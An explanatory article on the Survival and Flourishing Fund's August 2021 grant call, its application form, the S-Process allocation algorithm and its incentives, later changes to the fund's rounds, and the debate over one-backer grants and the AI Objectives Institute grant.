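# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's August 2021 call for applications and the grants that followed

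## What the August 2021 call offered, and to whom

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for a few wealthy donors who want to improve humanity's long-term chances of surviving and doing well. It collects applications from charities, recruits people to judge them, and recommends to the donors how much each charity should get. In August 2021 SFF called for applications to its second round of that year, SFF-2021-H2, and estimated that donors would give $8 million to $12 million in the round.

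The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) dates from 2019. By its own account, its first money was a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity that gives free services to university groups working on existential risk. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. BERI's grant programme ran on donations from Jaan Tallinn, who became SFF's main donor. According to *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing service Kazaa, and later an investor in and director of the AI company DeepMind. Habryka (2019), in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*, wrote that SFF was taking over "a significant chunk" of BERI's grantmaking, and that he was helping to hand out the money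 in SFF's first round.

Andrew Critch connects the two organisations. He trained as a mathematician, worked on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and founded BERI in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. SFF credits him with establishing the fund, with Tallinn's support, and co-developing the S-Process, the procedure and software that turn evaluators' judgments into grant amounts.

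That history probably explains why people sometimes credit Critch with the August 2021 call. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) has no named author. Most people know the call by the title of a post published on 4 August 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. That post, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until August 23rd* (Larks, 2021), copied SFF's text and added some encouragement, including the remark that SFF had "a relatively high acceptance rate". Larks is a forum user who had taken part in an earlier round, and the title follows the pattern of Habryka's from 2019. The footer of the application form shows that its maker used an account on Critch's personal web domain, which fits with his having helped to run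 SFF but isn't evidence that he wrote the announcement.

### Money and dates

SFF named two Funders in the call, a Funder being a donor whose money the round distributes. They were Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Applications had to arrive by the end of 23 August, Pacific time, and SFF planned to pay out at the end of November. Anyone who saw Larks's post on the day it went up had 19 days. SFF welcomed late applications too, with the warning that the Recommenders, the six people who would evaluate the field, had no obligation to look at them. (One late applicant got a grant anyway.)

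In its first round, in 2019, SFF planned to give away $1–2 million, so the top of the range had grown sixfold in two years. Most of that growth came between the second half of 2020 and the first half of 2021, when the estimate in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* rose from $2.5–3 million to $9–10 million.

Part of the reason may be how Tallinn had promised to give. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* set out a commitment for 2020 to 2024 and tied its size to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) calculated the 2021 commitment as 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, $718.11, or $14.4 million. He gave $22 million. Such a pledge grows when the crypto market rises, and SFF's rounds were one of the main outlets for it.

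### What counted as a suitable project

SFF listed no research topics. For guidance, applicants had the fund's mission and one link to a statement of what Tallinn was "more interested in funding". SFF asked each organisation to explain on the application form, in one to three sentences, how its work over the next few years would improve humanity's long-term prospects.

Tallinn's statement was much more specific. In the wording that stood in January 2022, five months after the call, he gave the main purpose of his philanthropy as reducing existential risks from advanced technologies such as AI. The August text probably differed little, since the statement belonged with policies he had drawn up for the whole 2020–2024 period. He argued for the choice under three headings that effective altruists commonly use to compare causes:

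- Importance: every other cause he knew of takes for granted that humanity will still exist.
- Tractability: relatively few institutions drive scientific and technological progress, so a donor can get more grip on its dangers than on a "diffuse" problem like global warming. Tallinn had also worked on the subject since 2009 and thought he had an edge in spotting good projects.
- Neglectedness: after more than a decade of growth, the field still received very little money for its size.

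He expected to pass over most other things, especially popular causes such as education, healthcare, the arts, and social causes in general. He said he thought many of these were very important, but that supporting them would take his attention away from existential risk.

This does not seem to have bound anyone very tightly. Under SFF's current policy, evaluators may, and sometimes will, support applications outside a Funder's priorities. By early 2022, its rounds had already funded a parliamentary group for future generations and work on charter cities, neither of which has an obvious link to dangerous technology. In August 2021, a charity working on AI risk could be fairly sure it was in scope, but for one doing something more unusual, that depended on convincing one of six people.

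### The application form

Eligibility depended mainly on legal status. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) required a receiving charity, a registered charity that would legally take the money. It had to hold 501(c)(3) status, the US tax exemption for charities, or show that it was the foreign equivalent of a public charity. A project without that status could apply through a host that had it, provided the two had an agreement. SFF warned that grants outside the US and UK might be harder to make. Each organisation could send one application.

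Individuals without a charity behind them could not apply to SFF, which referred them to a sister programme, then called Survival and Flourishing (SAF) and later renamed Survival and Flourishing Projects. The EA Forum's wiki that same month described the two bodies as sharing a mission and leadership but not formally related, with SAF making the smaller grants to individuals.

Applicants submitted a form and a long attachment covering their organisation's history and plans. Returning applicants could update their old attachment. The form asked for an organisation chart, a list of anonymised staff pay, a one-page budget and up to three links that SFF's advisors would find "legibly impressive and interesting". These are standard requests for a grant application, but SFF also asked for several figures about money where most funders ask for one.

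Applicants made a base request for a sum the organisation was fairly confident it would use over at least a year. If the organisation received the full amount, SFF would assume it wouldn't ask for more during that period. Applicants also had to say how sure they were of their spending plan, preferably as a percentage. They could also make an ambitious request for larger, less certain plans. This figure included the base request, so a charity with a base request of $30,000 and ideas for another $20,000 would enter $50,000.

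Then came a minimum and an optional maximum, which acted directly on the result. Call the sum that the S-Process allocates to a charity *x*, the charity's minimum *m* and its maximum *M*. The grant that SFF recommends is then:

- nothing, if *x* is less than *m*;
- *x*, if it lies between *m* and *M*;
- *M*, if *x* is greater than *M*.

Any part of an allocation that a charity doesn't receive goes to other applicants. In SFF's examples, a charity with a $10,000 minimum and a $5,000 allocation gets nothing, leaving $5,000 for other applicants, while a charity with a $1 million maximum and a $1.2 million allocation gets $1 million, leaving $200,000.

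Under this rule neither number can raise a charity's own grant, at least not directly. A charity that sets its minimum at $100,000 to look serious gets nothing if the process allocates it $90,000. A minimum makes sense only where a smaller sum would be of little use, say because it wouldn't cover the one salary the project depends on. The minimum might still affect the grant indirectly, since the Recommenders could see it and value the application differently. SFF also asked what the applicant would do with about half the base request, or with the minimum if that was more informative, which gave the Recommenders some idea of what the first dollars would buy as opposed to the last. Every applicant had to acknowledge that the final sum might be "considerably different" from the one requested.

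SFF also asked where else the organisation was seeking money and how likely those attempts were to succeed, which funders had turned it down and why, and whether any past supporter was "conspicuously absent" this time. The answers bear on how much good an extra dollar from SFF would do, because a charity about to receive a large grant from someone else needs that dollar less. They also let a Recommender know when another funder had looked at the same work and declined.

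Finally, applicants had to let SFF share the full application with its reviewers and with other interested funders. They could choose whether to let reviewers also disclose the existence of the application, the details of the basic request, the reviewers' numerical scores and their written comments. SFF said that some reviewers might favour applicants who allowed wide disclosure, because outsiders could then check the facts, while others would sympathise with applicants who preferred privacy.

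### How access has changed since

The application system has changed since the 2021 round, and the biggest change, the addition of Speculation Grants, began a few months after that round closed. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, SFF and Tallinn picked about 20 volunteers in 2022 and gave them a combined budget of roughly $4 million for quick grants outside the normal round. One volunteer, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, used his blog post *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) to invite readers to pitch charities for his $200,000 share. SFF's *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) opened Speculation Grants to anyone who applied at least a week before the deadline.

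A Speculation Grant is an advance on what the next funding round may recommend. If a volunteer, called a Speculator, approves *Y* dollars and the round recommends *Z*, the charity receives a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*), so its total is the larger of the two amounts. By February 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025), about 40 Speculators had some $20 million between them, and receiving a Speculation Grant had become the only way to guarantee a place in the round. Recommenders can let in an applicant without one, though SFF calls this rare. SFF points out that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant, but that figure leaves out applications that were never evaluated.

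Speculators aren't independent of the Recommenders either, because their budgets refill according to how highly the next round's Recommenders value the grants they made. A Speculator who wants to keep giving therefore has a reason to guess what those Recommenders will like. In 2021, a charity didn't need a Speculator to sponsor it if it had the right legal status and applied on time.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first accepted for-profit companies in the second half of 2023, initially only for grants that took no ownership stake (*SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*, 2023). In 2024 it added two tracks with their own Recommenders, one on AI and concentrations of authority and the other on using AI to help people with little power (*Freedom and Fairness Tracks*, 2026). That year it also began holding late applications until the following round (*Application Announcement*,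 2024). In its 2025 round, SFF introduced matching pledges, which pay out only as other donors give (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

| Round | SFF's estimate | Total paid or expected | Who could apply, or what was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | $1–2M | $2.01M | Charities and projects with a charity host |
| 2021-H2 | $8–12M | $9.61M | The same |
| 2022-H1 | $5–10M | $8.06M | Speculation Grants for early applicants |
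| 2023-H2 | $9–21M | $21.29M | For-profit companies |
| 2024 | $5–15M | $19.86M | Freedom and Fairness tracks |
| 2025 | $10–20M | $34.92M | Matching pledges |
| 2026 Main Round | $14–28M | $63.64M | Separate theme rounds alongside |

SFF's estimates have tended to be low. Counting the rounds left out of the table, only three have finished within the estimated range, all in 2021 and early 2022, and none has finished below it.

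The estimate for all of 2026 was $20–40 million. Of that, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) set aside $10–20 million for the main track, $2–4 million for each of the two specialised tracks, and $2–4 million for each of three theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The Main Round alone then far exceeded the estimate for all the rounds combined. Tallinn was the only Funder SFF had named when it invited applications, but by the time it published the results, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was also funding many of the grants.

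Charities in most countries can now apply, as can companies in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. A university may send several applications if they come from distinct projects. Individuals still need a charity to sponsor them. The climate round is perhaps the clearest sign of how much the scope has changed, since Tallinn once gave global warming as his example of a problem too diffuse to be a good target for his money.

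## How the S-Process turned six people's judgments into grants

In the 2021 round, each of the six Recommenders drew a curve for every applicant they valued, showing how much good the next dollar would do there, given how much money the charity already had. Software then used the curves to calculate each charity's grant. S-Process is short for "Simulation Process" because its users can change a curve and see how much each charity would get.

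Two participants have described how the S-Process works. Larks gave a rough summary in August 2021, based on an earlier round, and warned that he might be misremembering. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who was one of the six Recommenders in the 2021 round, published a much longer account afterwards. They agree on the main mechanism but put some steps in a different order.

### The round, step by step

Tallinn, the largest Funder, approached people he thought would make good Recommenders. He chose the final group from those who were willing, using a few rules of thumb, such as mixing new and returning people, and a source of randomness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names three of the six: Mowshowitz, Habryka and the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes. The others chose to stay anonymous. By then, the Casey and Family Foundation had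 joined Tallinn and McCaleb as a third Funder.

The Recommenders looked through the applicants, declared their conflicts of interest, and voted on those conflicts at the first of four long meetings. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the charity but couldn't fund it. Mowshowitz thought this mattered less than one might expect, because another Recommender could step in, but he believed his own conflict had cost Lightcone Infrastructure a decent amount of money.

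Next came a first pass over all the applications, in which each Recommender entered up to three things per charity:

- the first-dollar value, meaning how much good the first dollar would do;
- the last useful dollar, meaning the amount of funding beyond which more money would do no good;
- the concavity, meaning how the curve bends between those two points.

SFF calls the resulting curve a marginal value function. Unless a Recommender changed the concavity, it was a straight line. Call the first-dollar value *v₀* and the last useful dollar *L*. For a charity that already has *x* dollars, the value of the next one is then

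*v*(*x*) = *v₀*(1 − *x*/*L*).

If a recommender gives a charity a first-dollar value of 10 and a last useful dollar of $200,000, the next dollar is worth 10 at the start, 5 once the charity has $100,000, and nothing at $200,000. Recommenders also valued "hold", a virtual applicant that represented keeping the money for later rounds.

After this first pass, they investigated by reading, asking around and sometimes meeting the applicants, and revised their numbers as they went. At the second meeting they voted on which discussions would be most valuable, with the software showing where they disagreed. An optional extra meeting followed, then a third main one, and they locked their numbers late in that third meeting. Larks gives a slightly different order, in which the evaluators did their research first, then entered numbers, then read each other's notes and adjusted.

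The Funders also had curves, one for each Recommender. According to Larks, they read the notes, reviewed recordings of the discussions, and entered the same three kinds of input to describe how much good it would do to let each Recommender direct the next dollar. If a Funder drew straight lines for two Recommenders, with the same first-dollar value but one's last useful dollar set twice as high, that Recommender would direct twice as much money. In the 2021 round, the most heavily funded Recommender directed about twice as much as the least funded, or three times as much counting money sent to hold.

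Larks puts this weighting after the Recommenders have finished and before the software allocates anything. Mowshowitz gives two lists of steps, and the weighting comes after the allocation in one and before it in the other. The order probably doesn't matter, since the software can recalculate the allocation whenever someone changes a number. But Recommenders did have to choose numbers that would still make sense if their share of the money changed.

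In each step of the allocation, a Funder gives $1,000 to the Recommender with the highest current value on that Funder's curves, and the Recommender gives it to the charity with the highest current value on their own. The software then updates all the values and repeats the step until the money runs out. A grant from one Recommender therefore moves the charity down everyone else's curve too. Distributing $9.6 million this way takes about 9,600 steps.

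The Recommenders never voted on grants, so a charity needed only one Recommender who wanted strongly enough to fund it. Afterwards, the Funders could make final adjustments and could also fund things the process had not endorsed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement doesn't give the size of those adjustments.

### Why it paid to ask for more

Mowshowitz advised future applicants to ask for a lot of money, and the straight-line curve shows why. Suppose a Recommender values a charity's first dollar at 10 and each dollar held back at 5. The Recommender will fund the charity until its next dollar is also worth 5, which on a straight line happens halfway to the last useful dollar. If the last useful dollar is $200,000, the charity gets $100,000. If the charity can persuade the Recommender that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000, even though the Recommender still values its first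 dollar at 10.

More generally, if holding a dollar is worth *h*, the grant is *L*(1 − *h*/*v₀*). Doubling *L* always doubles the grant. When *h* is 5, doubling the first-dollar value *v₀* from 10 to 20 raises the grant by only 50%, from half of *L* to three quarters of it.

The charity didn't set *L* itself, but the Recommenders saw its base and ambitious requests, and Mowshowitz thought those figures anchored their estimates. The case for a larger sum could also be fairly thin. For example, a charity might say that with twice the money it wouldn't have to raise funds next year. Recommenders who noticed the problem could bend the curve so that it stayed high almost to $200,000 and then dropped, but Mowshowitz's impression was that such corrections came nowhere near removing the effect.

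The comparison with hold mattered because money was plentiful. Mowshowitz believed that any one of the six, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. A charity therefore mostly had to convince someone that funding it was better than waiting, and its grant then depended heavily on how much it could plausibly spend. He also worried that a charity that banks a large grant may find it harder to raise money the following year, which gives it a reason to expand whether or not it can do so well. The Recommenders told a few grantees that they needn't hurry to spend the money, but he didn't know whether that would help.

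His other advice to applicants was less mathematical. He thought applying was worthwhile because it took little effort and the average grant was large. It helped to have a familiar kind of plan, such as writing AI policy papers, and some small concrete successes to point to, which is hard on anyone attempting something ambitious that will probably fail. Knowing a Recommender, or someone a Recommender trusted, helped a lot because nobody had time to get to know every applicant from scratch. But too close a tie created a conflict of interest.

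Exaggeration did carry some risk. One organisation based a claim about its impact on a faulty calculation and didn't correct it when someone pointed out the problem. It still received a lot of money, but Mowshowitz thought it would have received substantially more otherwise. He had redone the calculation with the error corrected and still found plenty of impact, so the organisation would have done better to leave the claim out.

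### Whether it paid to be honest

Larks listed as one advantage of the S-Process that evaluators have less incentive to be dishonest than under other systems, though he didn't say which ones. He has a good point if the alternative is to average everyone's scores, because a judge could then help a favourite by exaggerating its score and hurt its rivals by marking them down. In the S-Process, a Recommender who multiplies all their numbers by ten changes nothing, because the software only compares that person's numbers with each other. A low score also can't stop another Recommender from funding a charity.

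However, a Recommender who gives a charity a low score can make someone else pay for it. Suppose Recommenders A and B direct $30,000 each and take turns. Every curve is a straight line with its last useful dollar at $100,000. A's first-dollar values are 10 for charity X, 5 for charity W and 0 for charity Y. B's are 8 for X, 6 for Y and 0 for W.

If A and B are both honest, they both start by funding X. Once X has $25,000, its next dollar is worth 6 to B, who switches to Y. A keeps funding X and would switch to W only once X had $50,000, but runs out of money first. X ends up with $42,500, Y with $17,500 and W with nothing.

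If A enters zero for X, all of A's money goes to W, and B has to support X alone. The table shows this and the other possible cases. The last two columns add up the value of every $1,000 granted, according to each person's true opinion.

| What they enter | X | Y | W | Total value to A | Total value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $42,500 | $17,500 | $0 | 335 | 364 |
| A enters zero for X | $27,100 | $2,900 | $30,000 | 362 | 205 |
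| B enters zero for X | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 | 255 | 357 |
| Both enter zero for X | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | 128 | 153 |

A gains from the lie because X loses only about $15,400 of the $30,000 that A withdraws. B makes up the rest with money that would have gone to Y. B can't gain from the same trick, because A was already spending everything on X and has nothing left to replace B's share. Retaliating wouldn't help B either, because B still does better by being honest if A lies.

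So Larks's claim holds for exaggeration, but the S-Process still gives a Recommender a reason to hide their support for a charity that someone else will fund. Mowshowitz described much the same temptation. Several Recommenders would often agree that a charity deserved funding, and whoever paid for it had less left for their own priorities. Late in the round, they could also see roughly what the final grants would be, which is the information A needs.

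He nevertheless reported that he had tried to avoid playing strategically and felt strongly that his colleagues had too. This is useful evidence about the atmosphere of the round, but it isn't conclusive, because a strategic zero looks just like a sincere low opinion. Recommenders also had reasons not to play strategically. They had to defend their views in front of the others, and one who acted very unreasonably could lose part of their allocation or not be invited to the next round. Mowshowitz suggested reducing the temptation by first funding any charity that most Recommenders would fund if they were acting alone.

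### Where the numbers fell short

Mowshowitz liked that the curves forced people to be concrete, but he thought they fitted his opinions badly. A charity might have excellent uses for its first $200,000 and acceptable uses for the next $200,000. The natural curve for that is high and fairly flat, then drops, then flattens out again. The 2021 software could bend a curve between its two endpoints but couldn't add the second bend. A Recommender who wanted a charity to get a particular sum could set an extreme concavity, so that the value stayed high up to that sum and then collapsed. Mowshowitz considered this rather dishonest for anyone who took the inputs seriously. SFF was already planning an update that would accept any curve that never rose.

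A bigger problem was that the Recommenders' numbers were too close together. Mowshowitz argued that if they had really estimated how much good each charity's first dollar would do, their answers should have differed by factors of ten or more. Nobody entered values that far apart, and in practice they mostly ranked the charities. If a Recommender gives two charities first-dollar values of 10 and 5, the weaker one starts to receive money once the stronger one has half of what it can usefully spend. With values of 500 and 5, the weaker one receives nothing until the stronger one has 99% of that amount. Closer values therefore spread the money more widely than the Recommenders' real opinions might justify.

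The Recommenders were also short of time, so they investigated only some of the charities, usually with one person spending a few hours on each, and relied on existing impressions for the rest. Mowshowitz said that a number of six- and seven-figure grants were based on remarkably little investigation. He couldn't have doubled the time he spent, and guessed that most of the others couldn't have either. He wanted paid assistants to look into every applicant before the round began, check facts, and question the Recommenders' numbers when they didn't seem to make sense, but he worried that this would favour charities whose work is easy for an assistant to assess.

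### Changes to the algorithm

The core of the S-Process has changed little. In its results for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) still described an algorithm that alternates among Recommenders. That round coincided with Lightspeed Grants, an offshoot run by Lightcone Infrastructure with Tallinn as its largest funder, and SFF entered Lightspeed's grants into its own simulation to avoid giving the same charities too much.

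SFF made a more substantial change a year later. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the addition of a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone else's. It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended, or about 9%. Adding such a participant gives a better chance to a charity that many people quite like but nobody likes best. The Future Society, for example, got nothing from any of that year's three tracks but $97,000 from the synthetic mean.

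With averaging, a Recommender who enters larger numbers than the others pulls the average their way, a problem the original method avoids. That is probably why SFF changed the calculation in 2025, weighting the curves to give each Recommender equal influence. In the same round, SFF had the algorithm raise the evaluation of charities that agreed to take some of their money as matching pledges, to reflect the outside donations they would have to attract.

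SFF has also used the curves to simulate how an extra $5 million or $15 million would have been allocated, and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received another $220,000 in the smaller scenario and $1.21 million in the larger one.

People outside SFF have given more attention to the temptation to let someone else pay. Lightspeed first worked out what each evaluator would fund alone. Where several would have funded the same part of a charity's budget, it split the cost between them and let them spend the money this freed on their next choices. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* describes a similar rule, under which funders split the cost of a shared project in proportion to how much each is giving in the round.

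If A and B had split the cost of X this way and answered honestly, X would have received about $47,300 and Y $12,700, for a total value to A of 361. Entering zero for X would still have given A 362, so A would have gained about 1 from that lie instead of 27. Lightcone Commons also pays its evaluators 2% of the money that funders assign to them, which could fund some of the time that the 2021 Recommenders lacked.

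## Grants that one Recommender backs and others oppose

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed the S-Process so that a project can get money if one Recommender is keen on it, even if others oppose it. A Recommender who finds a project dangerous leaves it unfunded, just as one who finds it dull does, and neither prevents a third from funding it. When SFF published the results of the 2021 round, it explained that the system generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that excite all of them, so the list of grants didn't represent the group's average opinion.

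### The case for needing only one backer

SFF didn't argue for the rule there, but the case for it goes roughly like this:

1. Good projects for the long-term future are often unusual, and well-informed people disagree about unusual projects.
2. A panel that funds only what most of its members like will therefore turn many of them down.
3. A bad grant mostly costs only its money.
4. So a panel should fund what one informed member strongly believes in, and accept some failures.

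Zvi Mowshowitz's experience supports the first premise. After serving a second time as a Recommender, he argued in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that many of the best opportunities have a small chance of a huge payoff. His examples were abstract mathematics that might change the world and policy work by people who seem in over their heads. He still found it hard to get anyone to take enough of these risks.

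People can also misunderstand an unusual project. In 2021, Mowshowitz at first thought Ought, a charity building research tools on the language model GPT-3, would do harm. After asking around, he realised he had been confused about its purpose, decided the charity was probably worth having, and no longer wanted to stop others from funding it.

The second premise follows from arithmetic. Suppose six people judge a good project independently, and each has a 30% chance of recognising it as good. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so at least one backs it about 88% of the time. Four or more back it only 7% of the time. If each also has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, at least one makes that mistake 47% of the time, and four or more do so 0.13% of the time.

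| Backers required | Good project gets funded | Harmful project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 47% |
| 2 | 58% | 11% |
| 3 | 26% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 7% | 0.13% |

Whether these odds favour the one-backer rule depends on how much damage a harmful project does. If good and harmful applications are equally common, requiring one backer is best when a harmful project's damage is less than about 0.85 times a good project's benefit. Requiring two is best between that and about 3.3 times. Requiring a majority is best only when the damage is almost 13 times the benefit.

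The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. One backer is enough if a bad grant only wastes its money and a good one achieves several times what it costs. But if some grants can do real damage, that is a reason to want a second opinion, though not necessarily a majority.

The conclusion also depends on the lone backer strongly believing in the project. In 2021, a grant often only had to seem better than holding the money, and a Recommender is more likely to mildly approve of a project by mistake than to be excited about it by mistake.

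### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why the third premise is risky. When any one of several well-meaning people can do something that affects everyone, the person who goes ahead is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few would do little harm, brought them in, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

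The idea comes from the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winner may have paid too much, since no other bidder thought the item was worth that price.

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, a project has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people sees *V* plus a random error. Let *F*(*d*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *d*. If *V* is negative, the probability that at least one person thinks it is positive is

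*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1, one person has about a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the value to be positive. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and about 65% with six. Each additional person makes the problem worse, even if everyone is careful and nobody is selfish or biased, because that person might also be wrong.

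A charity could do that kind of damage, for example, by speeding up the development of dangerous AI. Mowshowitz also worried that if funders pay for worthless work that looks right, they'll get more of it, even if the project itself does no harm.

The fit with grantmaking isn't perfect. A Recommender funds a charity but doesn't carry out the project, and the charity may find the money elsewhere, so stopping one grant might not stop the harm. Mowshowitz pointed out that if the six hadn't shared a process, they mostly wouldn't have noticed each other's objectionable grants.

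Bostrom and colleagues concede that, historically, mavericks who ignored their contemporaries seem to have brought about much progress, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of it.

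Mowshowitz sympathised somewhat with the mavericks, because he thought society was generally too quick to forbid things. But he thought the S-Process went to the opposite extreme. I think the historical defence is weaker here than for scientists or dissidents, because SFF had assembled these six people to give money away.

### What the Recommenders could do about it

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies: sharing information before deciding, adjusting one's own estimate, or deferring to the group. To adjust an estimate, a person should ask what the project is probably worth if they are the only one who likes it. Suppose true values are spread around zero as widely as the errors in people's estimates. Someone deciding alone should then support anything with a positive estimate, but each member of a group of four should require an estimate of at least 1. Deferring is simpler and doesn't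 require anyone to change their mind. Mowshowitz had done it a few months earlier, when he removed a note from one of his Covid posts because other people thought it drew attention to something it shouldn't.

Discussion was the main safeguard against harmful grants in the SFF round. Recommenders were free to fund projects that others thought harmful, but they took the objections into account. Several organisations had potential backers at first but also critics who considered them harmful. Many of these organisations ended up without a grant, so persuasion had some of the effect of a veto.

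It also means that the six weren't independent, although the arithmetic above assumes they were. If they always agreed, a good project would get through 30% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time, however many backers the rule required. Compared with independent judgment, that makes the one-backer rule safer and the majority rule more dangerous. Discussion can also make each person's judgment more accurate, but it won't correct an error that everyone shares. Mowshowitz thought most of his colleagues reasoned largely within effective altruist frameworks, so they probably shared some errors before the first meeting.

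In extreme cases, a Recommender could resort to what Mowshowitz called an ultimatum, but nobody did. He believed somebody would have if one particular organisation had been about to receive money, and possibly for one or two others, but he wasn't sure it would have worked. He didn't explain what the threat would have been.

The Recommenders also started the round with the power to veto a grant's public endorsement, under a rule from the previous round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), any Recommender could keep a grant off the list of official recommendations, but the Funder could still make the grant. SFF said that all the grants it made itself would eventually appear on its homepage, though not as S-Process grants.

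In the second half of 2021, the six Recommenders unanimously gave up their veto. Mowshowitz wanted to give it up because he thought people would take his not using it as approval. With a veto, he would have felt obliged to block one organisation that got a grant, and two others if they had come closer to getting one. Without it, SFF could publish the grants without implying that every Recommender agreed with them.

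A veto over the grants themselves would have been a much bigger step. Bostrom and colleagues treat the power to block as the same problem in reverse. If each of six people independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, and any of them can block it, the project has a 47% chance of losing its grant.

A Recommender who opposed a grant could still complain in public. SFF let Recommenders publish their own inputs if they protected applicants' privacy and the identities of colleagues who wanted to stay anonymous.

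### The AI Objectives Institute

Mowshowitz used that freedom to criticise a $485,000 grant from Tallinn to the AI Objectives Institute, with the Foresight Institute as its receiving charity. He called it the only grant in the round he considered an active negative. He said he would have vetoed its endorsement if he still could, and wouldn't have named the institute publicly if a veto had kept it off the list.

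Peter Eckersley, co-founder and chief scientist of the new institute, described it on his homepage as a non-profit working on AI and "transformations of capitalism". He had spent many years as chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

Mowshowitz accepted that the institute was doing some worthwhile research on getting AI systems to do what people want. But he believed its larger aim was to bring AI under "democratic control" and then use it to impose a political agenda. He objected to anyone using AI this way, and he also strongly disagreed with the agenda he thought the institute had. Some other Recommenders had a milder worry, that the public would come to associate AI safety with a political cause. One reader asked him to explain his view, since the grant looked like a poor use of money to them but not obviously harmful.

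Eckersley, commenting as pde, replied that the institute had probably explained itself badly. He said it was trying hard not to have its own political agenda and wanted to hear from people with different politics, and he offered to talk. Mowshowitz agreed to a call but said that if the institute had no political agenda, its communications were highly misleading.

In a longer reply, Eckersley said that the institute's first publications had overemphasised one idea, that markets can be thought of as optimising systems and some of their bad results come from goals missing from what they optimise. He wanted to work out whether and how to add the missing incentives, not to dismantle markets. He also thought the institute had said too little about how often taxes, subsidies and regulations backfire. He saw those policy failures as closely related to AI safety failures, in which a system pursues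 the target it was given and produces something nobody wanted. The institute hoped to reduce both. He acknowledged that it might take positions on how a society should choose its economic goals.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital money, didn't think the comparison made sense. An AI system may have an objective that its designer can change, but a market is people trading for their own reasons, with no place in its "source code" to put a new goal. He thought markets go wrong because people who each pursue their own interests can end up with an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for anyone. He also asked how well Eckersley knew the large economics literature on market and government failure, and how the institute's approach differed from it.

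Dai is right that nobody writes a market's objective, but Eckersley's argument doesn't depend on anyone writing one. A pollution tax, for example, changes what a market produces. Economists have studied such taxes for about a century, though, which makes Dai's question about what the institute would add harder to answer.

The later evidence doesn't settle the argument about politics. Eckersley died in September 2022, and the entrepreneur Deger Turan took over. IAPP's *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023), which summarises a Wired article, listed the climate crisis, income inequality and "rampant nationalism" among the destructive forces the institute wanted to steer AI away from. Mowshowitz would probably have seen an agenda in that list. But *AI Objectives Institute*, a later profile on the donation site Every.org, describes a future built on public input,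 "free markets and scalable cooperation", which sounds more like Eckersley's account.

None of this shows that the grant did harm. Mowshowitz seems to have judged the institute largely by how it presented itself, and he and Eckersley apparently hadn't discussed it before the money was allocated. One of his colleagues had remarked that he always raised concerns nobody else would have anticipated. That makes him useful in the discussion, but it's also a reason not to let a single objection decide a grant. His complaint is still a fair criticism of the one-backer rule, since even a correct warning would have had no effect unless it persuaded the people funding the grant.

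### Conflicts of interest

A Recommender's conflicts of interest matter more when that person's support alone can be enough to fund a grant. Under SFF's conflict-of-interest rule, Mowshowitz recused himself from evaluating two applicants. He thought this was clearly necessary for the Median Foundation but was at first less sure about Lightcone Infrastructure. He often wrote on LessWrong, the discussion site that Lightcone runs, knew its staff well, and had a close friend there. Lightcone also planned to provide offices, meals and practical help for people doing work it considered important, and he decided he shouldn't judge a plan to make life better for people like himself.

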